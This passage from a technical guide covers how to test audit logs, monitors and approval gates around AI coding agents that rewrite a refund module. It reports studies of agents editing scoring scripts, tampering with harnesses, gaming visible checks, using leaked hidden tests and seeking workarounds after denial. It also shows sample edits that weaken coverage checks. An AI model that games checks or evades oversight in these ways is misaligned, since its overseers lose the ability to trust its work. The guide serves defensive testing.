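GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* finds a similar gap in what AI companies publish. OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors with invented transcripts of harmful behavior. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the flagged ones reach a person. Later filters can discard some of them first. If a monitor flagged 90% of the transcripts and the filters dropped half of those, people would see only 45%.

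A hook can also fail to record anything from the day it is installed. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the company, which makes search and security software, logged the actions of AI agents in the code editor Cursor on more than 1,100 machines. At first its deployment system showed success on every machine, but no events arrived. Cursor reads its hook settings only at startup, so the hook did not run on a machine until someone restarted the editor. Cursor also never ran the logging script if its path contained a space. Neither fault was visible in the script itself, but a tester can expose both within seconds by asking the agent to say hello and checking for a new log line.

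The shop should repeat the marked event after each change to the module, the monitor or the alert settings. It should also vary the event, because employees may learn to dismiss a familiar one. After responding, the duty manager can find out that the event was a test.

### Breaking the hooks on purpose

Tests usually run while every service works. Fault injection means breaking a service deliberately to see what the module does. For the shop, the expected results come from the last column of the hook inventory:

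| Fault | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The log store refuses connections | No payment |
| The log store accepts a connection but never replies | No payment, and an error after a set time |
| The log store fails between a payment and its outcome record | One payment and no retry, then no new refunds and an alert to finance |
| The monitor stops responding | Refunds continue for 10 minutes, then stop |
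| The approval service is down | Small refunds go ahead, large ones do not |

The shop checks each result against the provider's list, not the module's error messages. This directly tests for the swallowed exceptions described earlier, because only a version that swallows the error will pay during the outage.

Refused and stalled connections are worth testing separately, because a refusal raises an error at once, while a stall may leave the module waiting forever. A coding agent that notices the wait may add a time limit and let the payment continue when the time runs out, which changes the hook from failing closed to failing open.

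The test should also include the agent, because its reaction to an error can cause new effects. If `refund` stops working, for example, the agent might try the batch route. HarnessAudit includes 105 cases in which a tool misbehaves. A language model scores the agent on whether it admits the failure, avoids inventing a result, recovers safely and stays within bounds afterwards. The ten combinations tested averaged between 0.33 and 0.68 out of 1, so it would be unwise to assume that an agent will stop when a hook stops working.

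### Whether the action should stop

Elastic chose to let actions continue when logging fails. Cursor pauses before certain actions and waits for the hook's answer, so Elastic's script sends its approval before it tries to write anything. If the script then fails, the company loses a log line but the developer can keep working. Cursor also lets the action continue by default when a hook crashes, although a developer can set `failClosed` to block it instead. Elastic argues that developers will uninstall a system that slows them down, which would leave the company with no log.

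This is a reasonable choice for Elastic, which used the hooks only to observe. On its machines, file reads outnumber shell commands by about four to one, and one missing read seldom matters much.

A refund is different because the shop may be unable to get the money back. Failing open also means that anyone who can break the log can act without being recorded. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that an attacker can overflow a log buffer so that an agent's software skips records. If payments continue when this happens, the attacker can make unrecorded payments by overloading the hook, without having to disable it.

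If the module fails closed, the shop can't issue refunds when the log is unavailable. With a log store that works 99.9% of the time, that adds up to about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. The added delay is a weaker objection. Nian and colleagues report that, in tests, a gate that checks and records every tool call before it runs added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which is very little compared with the seconds a model often takes to respond.

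Some options fall between failing open and failing closed. When the log store is down, the module could write the request record to a protected local disk and send it later. The shop could also allow refunds below $20 during an outage, up to a fixed total. Each option needs its own test, which should cover what happens when the disk is full or the total is reached. For effects that are costly and hard to reverse, the module should fail closed by default, and whoever relies on the hook should approve any exception.

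If a team chooses to fail open, it needs to count the failures. Elastic also recommends this, and found that failure events showed when its hooks had stopped working properly after agent updates.

### Floods, missing fields and delay

A new version can pass the matching test and still make its logs less useful to whoever reads them, for example by burying the useful records. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) notes that one agent can produce dozens of records within seconds while hundreds of other agents are running. It therefore chooses which actions a language model should examine by applying fixed rules that take little compute. A rewrite that logs every retry could crowd the queue of actions to examine, or change the patterns that such rules look for.

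Reading only part of a log can also miss important records. In the sessions that Khan and Kumar K S studied, 48.1% of the transcript data lay beyond the limit of a tool that replays only 2 MiB per session. If a new version of a module writes ten times as much, the records people need may fall beyond such a limit even though nobody deleted them.

The shop can compare the number of records per refund with the baseline of two audit records and one monitor event. It can then repeat the marked-alert test at the highest expected volume. Shah and Kathrotia list flooding as a problem that their logging design does not solve, so a test at normal volume may be too easy.

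Missing fields can cause false alarms as well as missed problems. Shah and Kathrotia built a logging layer that records how information moves between an agent's prompt, history, memory and surroundings. They compared it with two thinner logs on 240 runs, half of which contained a planted fault:

| Log | Faults found | Fault-free runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% |
| Standard tracing format | 23.3% | 35.0% |
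| Full records | 98.3% | 0% |

The standard format kept no lasting record of approvals, so the check treated many approved actions as suspicious. Shah and Kathrotia planted the kinds of fault that their records were designed to reveal, so their 98.3% figure is probably too optimistic for other faults. The false-alarm result is more likely to hold outside their test. If a generated module drops the approver's name and half of the large refunds start to look unauthorized, reviewers may soon stop checking them.

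A test that only counts events can miss delays. Suppose a rewritten module collects 200 monitor events during the day and sends them all at midnight. Every event matches an action, but the duty manager can no longer stop a run of fraudulent refunds in the afternoon. The matching program should therefore also compare the time of each action with the time its event arrived, and report the longest delays as well as the average, since one late alert may be the important one.

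The right time limit for an alert depends on what people can do with it. In *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, Tarre (2026) describes a monitor that reviewed coding sessions only after they had ended and then sent suspicious cases to people. That can help investigators, but it can't stop an action during the session. The shop's inventory sets a 10-minute limit for the monitor, so an event that arrives after 11 minutes should fail the test even if its contents are correct.

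### Matching real refunds after release

The test can continue on live traffic. Once an hour, a program run by the finance team downloads the provider's list of refunds and compares it with the audit log, the approvals and the events the monitor received. Zhao recommends making this kind of comparison routinely for every class of consequential action, and naming in advance a second party to keep the independent record.

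Live matching also helps to interpret periods with no monitor events. Elastic treats a machine that is still active but sends no events as a warning sign. An hour without monitor events may just mean the shop was quiet, but if the provider lists 80 refunds in that hour, the monitor's feed is broken.

Some mismatches will have innocent causes: the provider's list may lag by a few minutes, or an employee may issue a refund by hand. The program should wait until the deadline in the inventory has passed before it reports a missing record. Giving the agent its own credential keeps manual refunds out of the comparison. Anything still unmatched should stay open until someone explains it.

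Checking payments takes little extra storage, because the provider keeps the list anyway. Storage matters more when a team has to record an agent's activity itself. In the third-vendor runs, Dai and colleagues needed a ledger at least 1.08 times the size of the records it checked, and they actually used 2.78 times as much storage because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step.

Real traffic reaches routes that the tests missed. A route used in 1% of cases has a 99% chance of appearing within the first 500 refunds. If 10,000 refunds all match their records, the 95% upper bound on the rate of unrecorded refunds falls to about 0.03%. But live matching finds a bypass only after the shop has paid the refund. The shop can limit the loss by sending a small share of refunds through the new version at first and automatically switching back to the baseline if a payment has no record by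 the deadline.

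## Testing whether an approval step still holds back the action

A $900 refund can have a matching approval in the log even though the customer got the money before anyone answered. Suppose the shop asks a coding agent to make large refunds faster, and the agent moves the approval request into the background:

```
pending = pool.submit(approvals.wait, order, amount, reason)  # returns at once
result = payments.refund(order, amount)
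approver = pending.result()                                   # error if rejected
audit.write("refund_done", order, amount, approver, result.id)
```

Every path to the payment still passes the line that requests the approval, so a static checker that treats this line as the hook reports no bypass. If the employee approves the payment, the outcome record contains a real approver's name, and the matching program finds nothing wrong unless it also compares the times of the approval and the payment. If the employee rejects it, `pending.result()` raises an error only after the money has been sent.

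Tests with a stand-in approver that accepts immediately can miss this fault as well. To find it, a test needs a stand-in that keeps the module waiting and then rejects the refund.

### Four clauses for an approval

The shop's inventory requires an acceptance before any refund above $100. Khan breaks this kind of requirement into four clauses:

| Clause | Situation | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | The run is waiting for a decision | No gated effect happens before the decision |
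| B2 | Someone rejects an effect | The rejected effect never happens |
| B3 | The run resumes after a pause | Each intended effect happens at most once |
| B4 | Someone cancels the run, or it times out | Once the caller knows that the run has stopped, no further effect happens |

A gated effect is one that the approval step is supposed to hold back. It counts as having happened once the tool can no longer undo it on its own, for example when the payment provider receives the request. The module may therefore look up the order and prepare the payment while it waits for approval.

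The team has to decide which actions must wait for each approval. While a $900 refund awaits approval, a $40 refund on another order can go ahead because the shop doesn't require approval for it. An email telling the first customer that the $900 is on its way should also wait.

All four clauses forbid something, so a module that never pays anyone satisfies them. The shop also needs a test that an accepted refund goes through.

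Developers have good reason to expect at least B1 from an agent framework. LangChain, which makes the LangGraph framework, describes LangGraph's interrupts as a way to "pause graph execution", and according to OpenAI, "the run pauses until you approve or reject it". The Strands Agents documentation is more explicit and warns that tools running at the same time will execute unless something interrupts them too.

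### Probing six frameworks

Khan tested six open-source frameworks with probes, each the smallest workflow that can reveal one kind of violation. A probe's steps are ordinary functions, with no language model, so the result depends only on the framework. One function stands in for the real action and adds a line to a log at the point where the action could no longer be undone. Khan defined the violation before running each probe, so each result is yes or no.

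For B1, one workflow step contains an approval request and a separate action side by side. It is a violation if the action appears in the log while the run is waiting. For B3, a step performs an effect and then asks for approval. It is a violation if the effect happens again after someone approves. For B4, Khan cancels a run, or lets its deadline pass, while a tool is working. The framework fails if the tool's effect appears after the framework has reported the stop.

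| Framework | Parallel action ran during the pause | Effect ran twice on resuming | Effect after cancellation | Effect after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
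| CrewAI | No gate before actions | Not tested | Yes | No, but it reports the timeout late |

In all five frameworks with a gate before execution, the parallel action went ahead during the pause. A rejection comes too late to stop it, which also violates B2. The frameworks run several branches within one step, and a pause for approval stops only its own branch. The other branch finishes before the framework returns control to the program that could deliver a decision, so a faster decision would not help. Khan varied the pause in LangGraph from zero to two seconds, and the action went ahead in all 20 trials at each length.

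At least in LangGraph, the problem is limited to effects on other branches that are due in the same step as the approval. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows, each with one approval, and all 577 such effects ran during the pause. None of the 363 effects after the approval on its own path did, nor did any of the 331 due in later steps on other branches. A reviewer of a LangGraph module can therefore concentrate on effects that share a step with the approval.

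Whether cancellation stops a tool can depend on how the tool runs, which few reviewers would connect with oversight. In the Python frameworks, a tool running in a separate thread kept going after the cancellation. Three of these frameworks stopped the same tool when Khan wrote it as asynchronous code, which hands control back to the framework while it waits. A rewrite that moves a payment into a thread for speed can therefore break B4 without changing any approval code.

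Workflow engines that save each completed step solve only part of the problem. When Khan ran the same tests on one of them, Temporal, it avoided the double execution, but the parallel action still went ahead. This is a limit of the engine, but it doesn't contradict Temporal's documentation.

All these results are for releases from around July 2026, and later versions may behave differently. A team can rerun the probes with little effort whenever it updates its framework.

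### How often models trigger the problem

The parallel violation can occur only if something requests two actions at once. Khan ran each of four models 100 times on each of three tasks that tended to prompt such requests, and passed the models' requests to LangGraph. An action went ahead during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek. No action went ahead during the pause when Khan sent every effect through a gate outside the framework, which a later section covers.

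Khan's test program put the approval on one branch and the consequential action on another, so every parallel request led to a violation. The 18% rate therefore measures how often these models make parallel requests on three selected tasks, not how often approvals fail in real products.

On more ordinary tasks, models mostly took consequential actions one at a time. Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark by other researchers, and recorded 431 turns with tool calls. The models often looked up several things in parallel. In Khan's own tasks, models had combined a consequential action with a harmless lookup in the same batch, but none of the 71 τ-bench batches with a consequential action did so. GPT-4o put two or more consequential actions into one batch in 9 of its 52 such batches. Claude never did, but with only 19 batches, its true rate could be as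 high as about 15%.

Whether a model requests several actions at once seems to depend more on the type of task than on the model's caution. When Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each needed two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Such jobs aren't rare. The reference solutions for 45 of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks include at least two changes.

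Khan also collected 13 public reports of related failures in pausing, resuming and cancelling. None describes an action that went ahead while someone was deciding whether to approve it, although a person who rejects an action may never check whether it happened anyway.

Calling a model that usually makes changes one at a time offers little protection once the code itself runs them in parallel. The shop's batch route starts all its payments at once, whichever model calls it.

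### Approving the exact action

The pause is only useful if the employee's answer applies to the action that runs. European payment rules have a similar requirement for bank customers: the code that authorizes a remote payment must be tied to the amount and the payee, the customer must see both, and a change to either makes the code invalid. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, apply this idea to agents and define seven properties of a sound approval:

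| Property | What it means for a refund |
|---|---|
| Agent independence | Nothing the agent controls can produce or answer the approval |
| Effect binding | An approval of $50 cannot release $900 |
| Freshness and single use | The approval expires, and it releases one payment |
| Trusted rendering | Trusted code builds the display from the actual call, and different refunds look different |
| Non-repudiation | An outsider can later verify which refund the approver's device signed |
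| Scope integrity | "Allow similar refunds" covers only what the employee agreed to, up to a set number and date |
| Flood resistance | The agent can't get an acceptance by sending request after request |

To bind an approval, a trusted service first converts the call to a canonical form, with the fields in a fixed order and format, so that the same call always has the same hash. It stores the call and the hash with the approval:

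```
call     = canonical("refund", request=72, order=5512, amount=900)
approval = {id: 31, call: call, digest: hash(call), expires: "15:30", used: no}
```

When the agent comes back with approval 31, the service hashes the call the agent is now requesting. If any field has changed, the hash won't match the approved call's, and the service refuses. Otherwise it marks the approval as used and executes the stored call. In scripted tests by Kodathala and colleagues, approvals that weren't bound to a specific call released a changed action every time, while bound approvals never did.

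Binding doesn't help if the employee misunderstands the request. An agent that writes its own approval message can describe a $900 refund as "the refund we discussed", and the employee then approves the payment based on that description. Kodathala and colleagues therefore build the display from the stored call. The display shows every argument, lists all recipients in the title, makes invisible characters visible, and keeps the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted.

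Showing the literal command is often not enough for the user to judge what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and links 31 of them to approval prompts that gave the user too little information. It gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but allows whatever code the script contains. A better prompt would list the files the script will change, if the harness can determine them in advance.

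Kodathala and colleagues measured the effect of the display on 15 language models acting as approvers. The models refused 30% of harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw the trusted display. With the display, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, up from none. Placeholder text in the test cases caused most of these refusals, and without those refusals the rate would have been about 2%. The study had no human participants, so the improvement for people could be quite different.

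### Spending an approval once

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, give an exact rule for single use. Agenra is a language for writing agents' permissions, with a core whose properties the researchers proved in Lean, a proof checker. Let Π be the set of approvals that reviewers have issued and U the set of approvals already used. A call c may run only if

some approval p is in Π but not in U, and p matches c's operation and arguments exactly.

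The monitor adds p to U before it starts the tool. If the tool then fails, p stays in U, and a retry needs a new approval. This is inconvenient when the failure was harmless, but a payment that seems to have failed may have gone through, and a retry could send it twice. The agent also needs a new approval to send a summary it has recomputed, even if the text is exactly the same.

Shivakumar and colleagues prove that each approval releases at most one call, including calls that fail. The proof assumes that the monitor handles one call at a time. If a parallel module doesn't enforce this, two threads could both read the same payment approval as unused before either marks it as used, and both could pay. Checking and marking must therefore be a single operation that no other thread can interrupt.

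### An audit of ten runtimes

Kodathala and colleagues also audited the approval mechanisms of ten agent runtimes, the software that runs an agent's loop. They ran nine of them with fixed replies in place of a model and reviewed the code of the tenth, OpenClaw.

The binding test checked who could change an action after its approval. A mechanism fails if a person who can resume the run can change the action, is partial if only a person who can edit the run's saved state can, and passes if neither can. The single-use test involved trying each approval again, trying it on another call, and restoring an earlier saved state before resuming. A mechanism is partial on this test if an approval works only once in normal use but works again after the restore.

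| Approval mechanism | Effect binding | Single use | Flood resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Pass | Partial | Fail |
| AutoGen, approval function | Pass | Pass | Not run |
| MCP Python SDK | Pass | Not applicable | Fail |
| Google ADK | Partial | Partial | Fail |
| LangGraph | Fail | Partial | Fail |
| Agno | Fail | Partial | Fail |
| Pydantic AI | Fail | Partial | Fail |
| CrewAI, hook before each tool call | Fail (low severity) | Pass | Not run |

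The table leaves out OpenClaw, smolagents (which has no built-in approval), and the general human-input features of CrewAI and AutoGen. It lists CrewAI as having an approval gate, although Khan found none. Kodathala and colleagues tested a later release and counted a hook that developers can use to block a tool.

The OpenAI SDK ties each approval to a fixed set of arguments and rejects a resumed run whose arguments differ. LangGraph and Agno execute the action with whatever arguments are in the saved state when the run resumes. An ordinary bug could therefore cause them to execute an action the employee didn't approve, for example if a rewritten module recalculates the refund amount while the employee is deciding.

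The OpenAI SDK also passed Khan's test for double execution but only partly passed the single-use test. The difference comes from restoring an earlier state. A harness that does this to recover from crashes could use the same approval twice, even though it resumes correctly in normal operation.

The other properties were harder to measure. Kodathala and colleagues counted agent independence as failed, without a test, wherever the approval code runs in the agent's own process. They concluded from the code and documentation that no runtime they audited produces an approval record that an outsider could verify, and that most leave the display to the developer. They did not audit Claude Code, Codex or Cursor. The results cover each runtime's documented approval feature, and a careful team can close several of the gaps in its own code.

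### When a rewrite adds parallelism or retries

In the original refund module, the program stops at `approvals.wait` and can't reach the payment until someone accepts. A rewrite can lose this protection through changes that have nothing to do with approvals. Suppose a coding agent moves the batch route to LangGraph and puts the whole batch in one step:

```
def refund_batch_step(batch):
    for i in batch.small:
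        payments.refund(i.order, i.amount)
    approver = interrupt(batch.large)       # the run pauses here
    for i in batch.large:
        payments.refund(i.order, i.amount)
```

No large refund goes out during the pause, so B1 holds. But according to LangChain's documentation, LangGraph reruns the paused step from the beginning when a run resumes, so every customer with a small refund gets it twice once the employee accepts. A test batch with only large refunds would not reveal this.

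Developers in the LangChain forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume* describe splitting the step in two as a workaround. For the shop, one step could collect all the decisions and the next could make all the payments in parallel. This also resolves B1, because no payment shares a step with an approval. Khan argues that when an approval pauses only its own branch, the violation can be avoided only if the other effects in the step wait for the decision or something outside the step's schedule admits each effect. Waiting is simpler for the refunds, though one slow decision then delays the whole batch.

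Retries cause a different problem. Many payment providers refuse a second payment with the same ID, which makes it safe to retry after a timeout. The protection disappears if the module creates the ID inside the part that it repeats:

```
@retry(times=3)
def pay(order, amount):
    request_id = new_id()                   # a different ID on each attempt
    return payments.refund(order, amount, request_id)
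```

If the provider pays but its reply gets lost, the next attempt looks like a new refund. Khan suggests building the request ID from the name of the intended effect or from a hash of its arguments. A hash of the order and amount would suit the shop poorly, because a customer can be owed two separate $40 refunds on one order, and the provider would refuse the second. That error is visible, unlike a double payment. The shop can avoid both errors by assigning the ID when the refund is first requested and keeping it through every retry and restart.

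### A test list for the refund module

The tests below check the clauses and the binding rules. The stand-in approver can wait, accept or reject on command, and the shop reads the results from the payment provider's list in test mode.

| Checks | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | Request $900 and leave the approval unanswered for a minute | No payment |
| B1 | Do the same with a batch of one $900 refund and three $40 refunds | Three payments of $40, and no email about the $900 |
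| B2 | Reject the $900 refund, then send a late acceptance | No payment, and a rejection record |
| B3 | Accept the $900 refund in the mixed batch | One payment for each of the four refunds |
| B3 | Accept, then lose the provider's reply so that the module retries | One payment |
| B3 | Accept, let the payment finish, then restore the state from before it and resume | One payment |
| B4 | Cancel the run during the pause, then accept | No payment |
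| B4 | Cancel while a payment is in progress | No payment after the module confirms the cancellation |
| B4 | Let the approval request expire | No payment, even if someone accepts later |
| Binding | Accept $50, then change the amount to $900 before the module resumes | No payment of $900 |
| Single use | Use one acceptance from two threads at once | One payment |
| Display | Compare the approver's screen with the call | Same order, amount and recipient |
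| Normal use | Accept a $900 refund and change nothing | One payment of $900 |

The second cancellation test needs care, because the shop can't recall a payment that the provider has already received. The module can satisfy B4 by waiting for the provider's answer before it confirms the cancellation. It fails if a payment goes through after it reports that the run has stopped.

The provider's clock and the approval service's clock may differ by a few seconds, but a one-minute pause still makes the order of events clear. The program should also keep checking for payments for a while after each rejection or cancellation, since the test is meant to catch late payments.

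Most of these tests can call the module directly, without a model, so the shop can run them on every new version. The shop should also repeat the rejection test with the agent running. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents look for another way when someone denies a request. If the agent splits the rejected refund into smaller ones, as in the earlier example, the module passes B2 but violates the shop's rule against further refunds on that order.

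### Whether the employee decides well

A module can pass every test on this list even if the employee accepts everything without reading it. Khan explicitly leaves the quality of the decision out of scope, and Agenra checks that an approval exists but not whether it was justified.

Reviewer fatigue can weaken an approval step. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports involve users who had turned on automatic approval, in some cases because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a wish to keep moving, so a high acceptance rate doesn't show that people trust the agent. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical guards. The first sends a reviewer five requests, and the reviewer reads each one. The second protects less even though it sends hundreds, because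 the reviewer clicks through a harmful one near the end.

Kodathala and colleagues simulated this trade-off, assuming that each request makes the user more likely to accept the next one carelessly. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the agent asked about every action, 62% when it never asked, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. The fatigue rates are assumptions, and changing them changes the ranking, so the shop can't use the simulation to decide where to set its limit.

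Some products are already designed to request approval less often. OpenAI's Codex automatically approves actions inside its sandbox and requests approval only when an action would reach outside it, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The shop's $100 threshold has a similar purpose.

A rewrite can satisfy every clause and still send employees more approval requests than they will read carefully. If the new batch route requests approval for each of fifty small refunds separately, it holds back every payment correctly but gives the employee fifty more requests to read. The shop should therefore compare the number of approval requests per hundred refunds with the baseline. It can also measure how long employees take to answer, since someone who accepts forty refunds in a row, each within two seconds, is probably not reading them.

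## Keeping the checks out of the author's reach

A pass on all of these tests means little if the agent that wrote the module could also edit the tests. In one of OpenAI's October cases, an agent replaced a test that required the monitor with one that forbade it. Less obvious edits also work. The shop's new version had an action coverage rate of 85%, and any one of these lines could get it through:

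```
REQUIRED_COVERAGE = 0.80                           # was 1.00
requests = [r for r in requests if not r.batch]    # leaves out the batch refunds
copy("results/new_version.json", "baseline.json")  # new version becomes the baseline
```

An agent can make such edits without meaning to deceive anyone. If its task is to get the tests to pass, it may decide, sometimes correctly, that a failing test is out of date.

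### Tampering in self-improving agents

Wang and colleagues looked for edits like these in the published records of five AI systems. They call a harness change tampering if it raises an agent's measured performance without a real gain in ability, or if it breaks an integrity condition. They label each case by the operation it affects: running a variant, evaluating it, selecting which one to keep, recording results, or passing material to later rounds. They also label it by the obligation it violates. The examples here are invented for the shop:

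| Obligation | What must hold | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The measurement supports the conclusion | Coverage comes from single refunds only |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what happened | The program measures 85% and saves 100% |
| Procedural integrity | A decision follows its set procedure | The program accepts a version before the rejection test |
| Authorization and access | Actions stay within permitted limits | The author reads the hidden test requests |
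| Protected artifacts | Protected files keep their contents | The author overwrites the baseline |
| Provenance | Each result belongs to the right version | Old results appear under the new version's name |
| Completeness | Every required item is present | The test has no batch refunds |

Real harness changes come without verified labels, so Wang and colleagues first tested their auditors on seeded defects. They took recorded changes from three self-improving systems and had GPT 5.6 Sol plant tampering in them. Each planted edit had a harmless twin, in the same place and with the same apparent purpose. In one test, with 1,765 samples, the auditor judged lines that the researchers pointed out. In the other, with 1,801 samples, it had to find the tampering itself. These are six of the ten auditors:

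| Auditor | Correct on marked lines | Tampering found unaided | Harmless twins flagged | Cost of the unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 7.4% | $69 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |

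Random guessing gets about 50% on the marked lines. The trained Qwen model found most of the tampering only because it flagged nearly everything. Even the best auditors were much worse at naming the operation and obligation than at spotting that something was wrong.

Wang and colleagues then ran Luna, the cheapest of the good auditors, on the real changes:

| System | What it changes | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Findings carried by the final best agent |
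|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | Agent designs written as code | 84.6% | 1.12 | Not traceable |
| HyperAgents | Its own agents and the way it improves them | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own coding agents | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | Research workspaces, not its own harness | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | Workflows | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

These rates are rough because Wang and colleagues inspected only a sample of Luna's findings by hand. If Luna flagged each harmless edit independently 6.3% of the time, a change with ten harmless edits would have a 48% chance of at least one false finding. The true figure may be lower, because the harmless twins were built to look like tampering, unlike most ordinary edits. But Luna also missed a quarter of the planted cases.

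The findings also cover much more than lost oversight hooks. In HyperAgents, 59% of them were in evaluation code. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, 30% were in code that records results and versions, including logging, which is closer to the subject here. In both systems, some findings from the first ten iterations remained in the final best agent, 80 to 100 iterations later.

### Separate storage, owners and builds

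The obvious safeguard is to store the tests, the comparison program and the baseline where the AI author can't change them. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, recommend this for any self-improving harness, and recommend protecting audit logs and permissions the same way. The Darwin Gödel Machine already does this in part, since its agents can't edit the program that keeps the archive and picks parents. But Zhang and colleagues chose this to save compute, and they suggest letting future versions edit that program too.

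Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of this separation. They gave agents three machine learning tasks, such as classifying images, in a workspace that also held the scoring script. The agents ran on two fairly weak open models, TinyLlama and a Qwen model, and were told only to improve the score. In half of the runs, the agents edited the scoring script or otherwise changed the reported score. When the researchers computed the score with a clean copy of the script kept outside the workspace, the agents could still edit their own copy, but none of their edits affected the result.

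The clean copy raised the median running time by about 25–31%. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, full protection added only about 2%, so most of the added time seems to come from the extra rounds of evaluation that active agents trigger. The 50% rate of scorer edits may also be weak evidence about agents in general. Atinafu and Cohen pooled two agent designs and found the same rate for both models, so one design may have edited the scorer every time and the other never.

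They also ran scripted attacks that tried both to change the score and to read the test data during training. Protecting only the scorer or only the data left the other open to every attack. When both were protected, all 240 attacks failed. The shop would make a similar mistake if it locked the tests but left the baseline writable.

A less obvious drawback of separate storage is that it slows down changes. If the shop adds store credit to the refund module, the coding agent can't update the tests to match, so someone else has to. A team in a hurry will be tempted to give the agent write access to them for an afternoon.

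Some files have to stay in the repository with the module, including alert settings and the hook calls. The shop can name a separate owner for these files. Code hosts such as GitHub let a team list owners for particular files and block a merge until an owner approves it. The list needs an owner too, or the agent can remove an entry from it. Ownership works by file, so if the payment code and the hooks share a file, every small fix has to wait for the owner. Putting the hooks in their own file reduces the waiting and makes changes to them easier to see.

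Signing the baseline protects against someone swapping it for another. The owner computes a hash of the hook inventory, the accepted settings and the test results of the reviewed version, and signs it with a key that the author doesn't have. The comparison program won't run if the signature doesn't match. Each legitimate change to the baseline needs a new signature, and someone has to keep the key safe. The signature proves that the owner approved this baseline, but not that the owner read it carefully.

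The last of these safeguards is a fresh build. An agent's workspace can contain an altered test runner, a patched library or a results file from an earlier run. An independent process avoids these by fetching the source code, installing the libraries from a fixed list, building the module and running the tests itself. It should also release the exact build it tested, because the results apply only to that build. This takes some minutes of computing per change and requires maintaining a second environment.

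Even a fresh build runs the author's code. If a test imports the module into its own process, the module can replace the test's functions as it loads, including the one that reports failure. The shop can avoid this by running the module and the comparison program in separate processes and using the payment provider's list as the evidence.

### Checks the author does not see

An author who can read a check can write code just to pass it. The Darwin Gödel Machine gamed its checks more often when it could see the checking functions, but Zhang and colleagues gave no rates, so it isn't clear how much hiding the functions helped. Hiding them didn't stop the gaming entirely, since the version that removed the markers came from a run with hidden functions.

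Hiding the checks has a drawback for an honest author. A coding agent that never learns that refunds above $100 need an approval may well write a batch route without one, then fail a test for reasons it can't work out. It might try one change after another until something passes, which is the behavior that hidden checks are supposed to prevent.

The shop can get most of both benefits by publishing the requirements and hiding the test cases. The author gets the whole hook inventory and the trace properties, but not the particular requests, such as a batch of 37 refunds in which one is for $100.01 and times out on the first attempt. A module that meets the requirements will pass whatever the requests are. Stating a requirement is not enough by itself, though. In an experiment by Shah and Kathrotia, an automated search added a rule to an agent's instruction file against finishing with no changes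 or with untested changes. On tasks from an unfamiliar project, the share of runs that ended this way rose from 15% to 30%.

Hidden test cases can leak to the agent they are meant to check. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) found that the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor, Hyperagents, left hidden tests and reference solutions in the history of the repository they gave to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found and used them. Giving the agent a copy of the files without the history would have prevented this.

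Feedback also leaks information about the checks, and this is harder to prevent because an author needs some feedback to repair anything. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's runs on one coding benchmark, the model that proposes the next change reads the parent agent's log, which includes the hidden test results, according to *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026). Its instructions are to propose general improvements rather than fixes for a single task. The shop could report which property failed ("a payment had no request record before it") but not which request exposed the failure, and reserve a separate set of requests for the final decision.

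### A penalty or a hard condition

An automated search needs a rule that turns lost hooks into a decision. The most natural addition to a score is a penalty:

adjusted score = task score − λ × (1 − action coverage rate),

where λ sets how much a lost record counts. Suppose the search has two candidates and λ is 0.5:

| Candidate | Task score | Action coverage rate | Adjusted score | If coverage must be 100% |
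|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 100% | 0.800 | Accept |
| B | 0.90 | 85% | 0.825 | Reject |

With the penalty, the search picks B, which leaves 15% of refunds without a record. Raising λ to 1 cuts B's adjusted score to 0.75, so the search picks A. But a faster B with a task score of 0.97 would get 0.82 and be picked again. The search picks B whenever B's task score exceeds A's by more than λ times the share of missing records.

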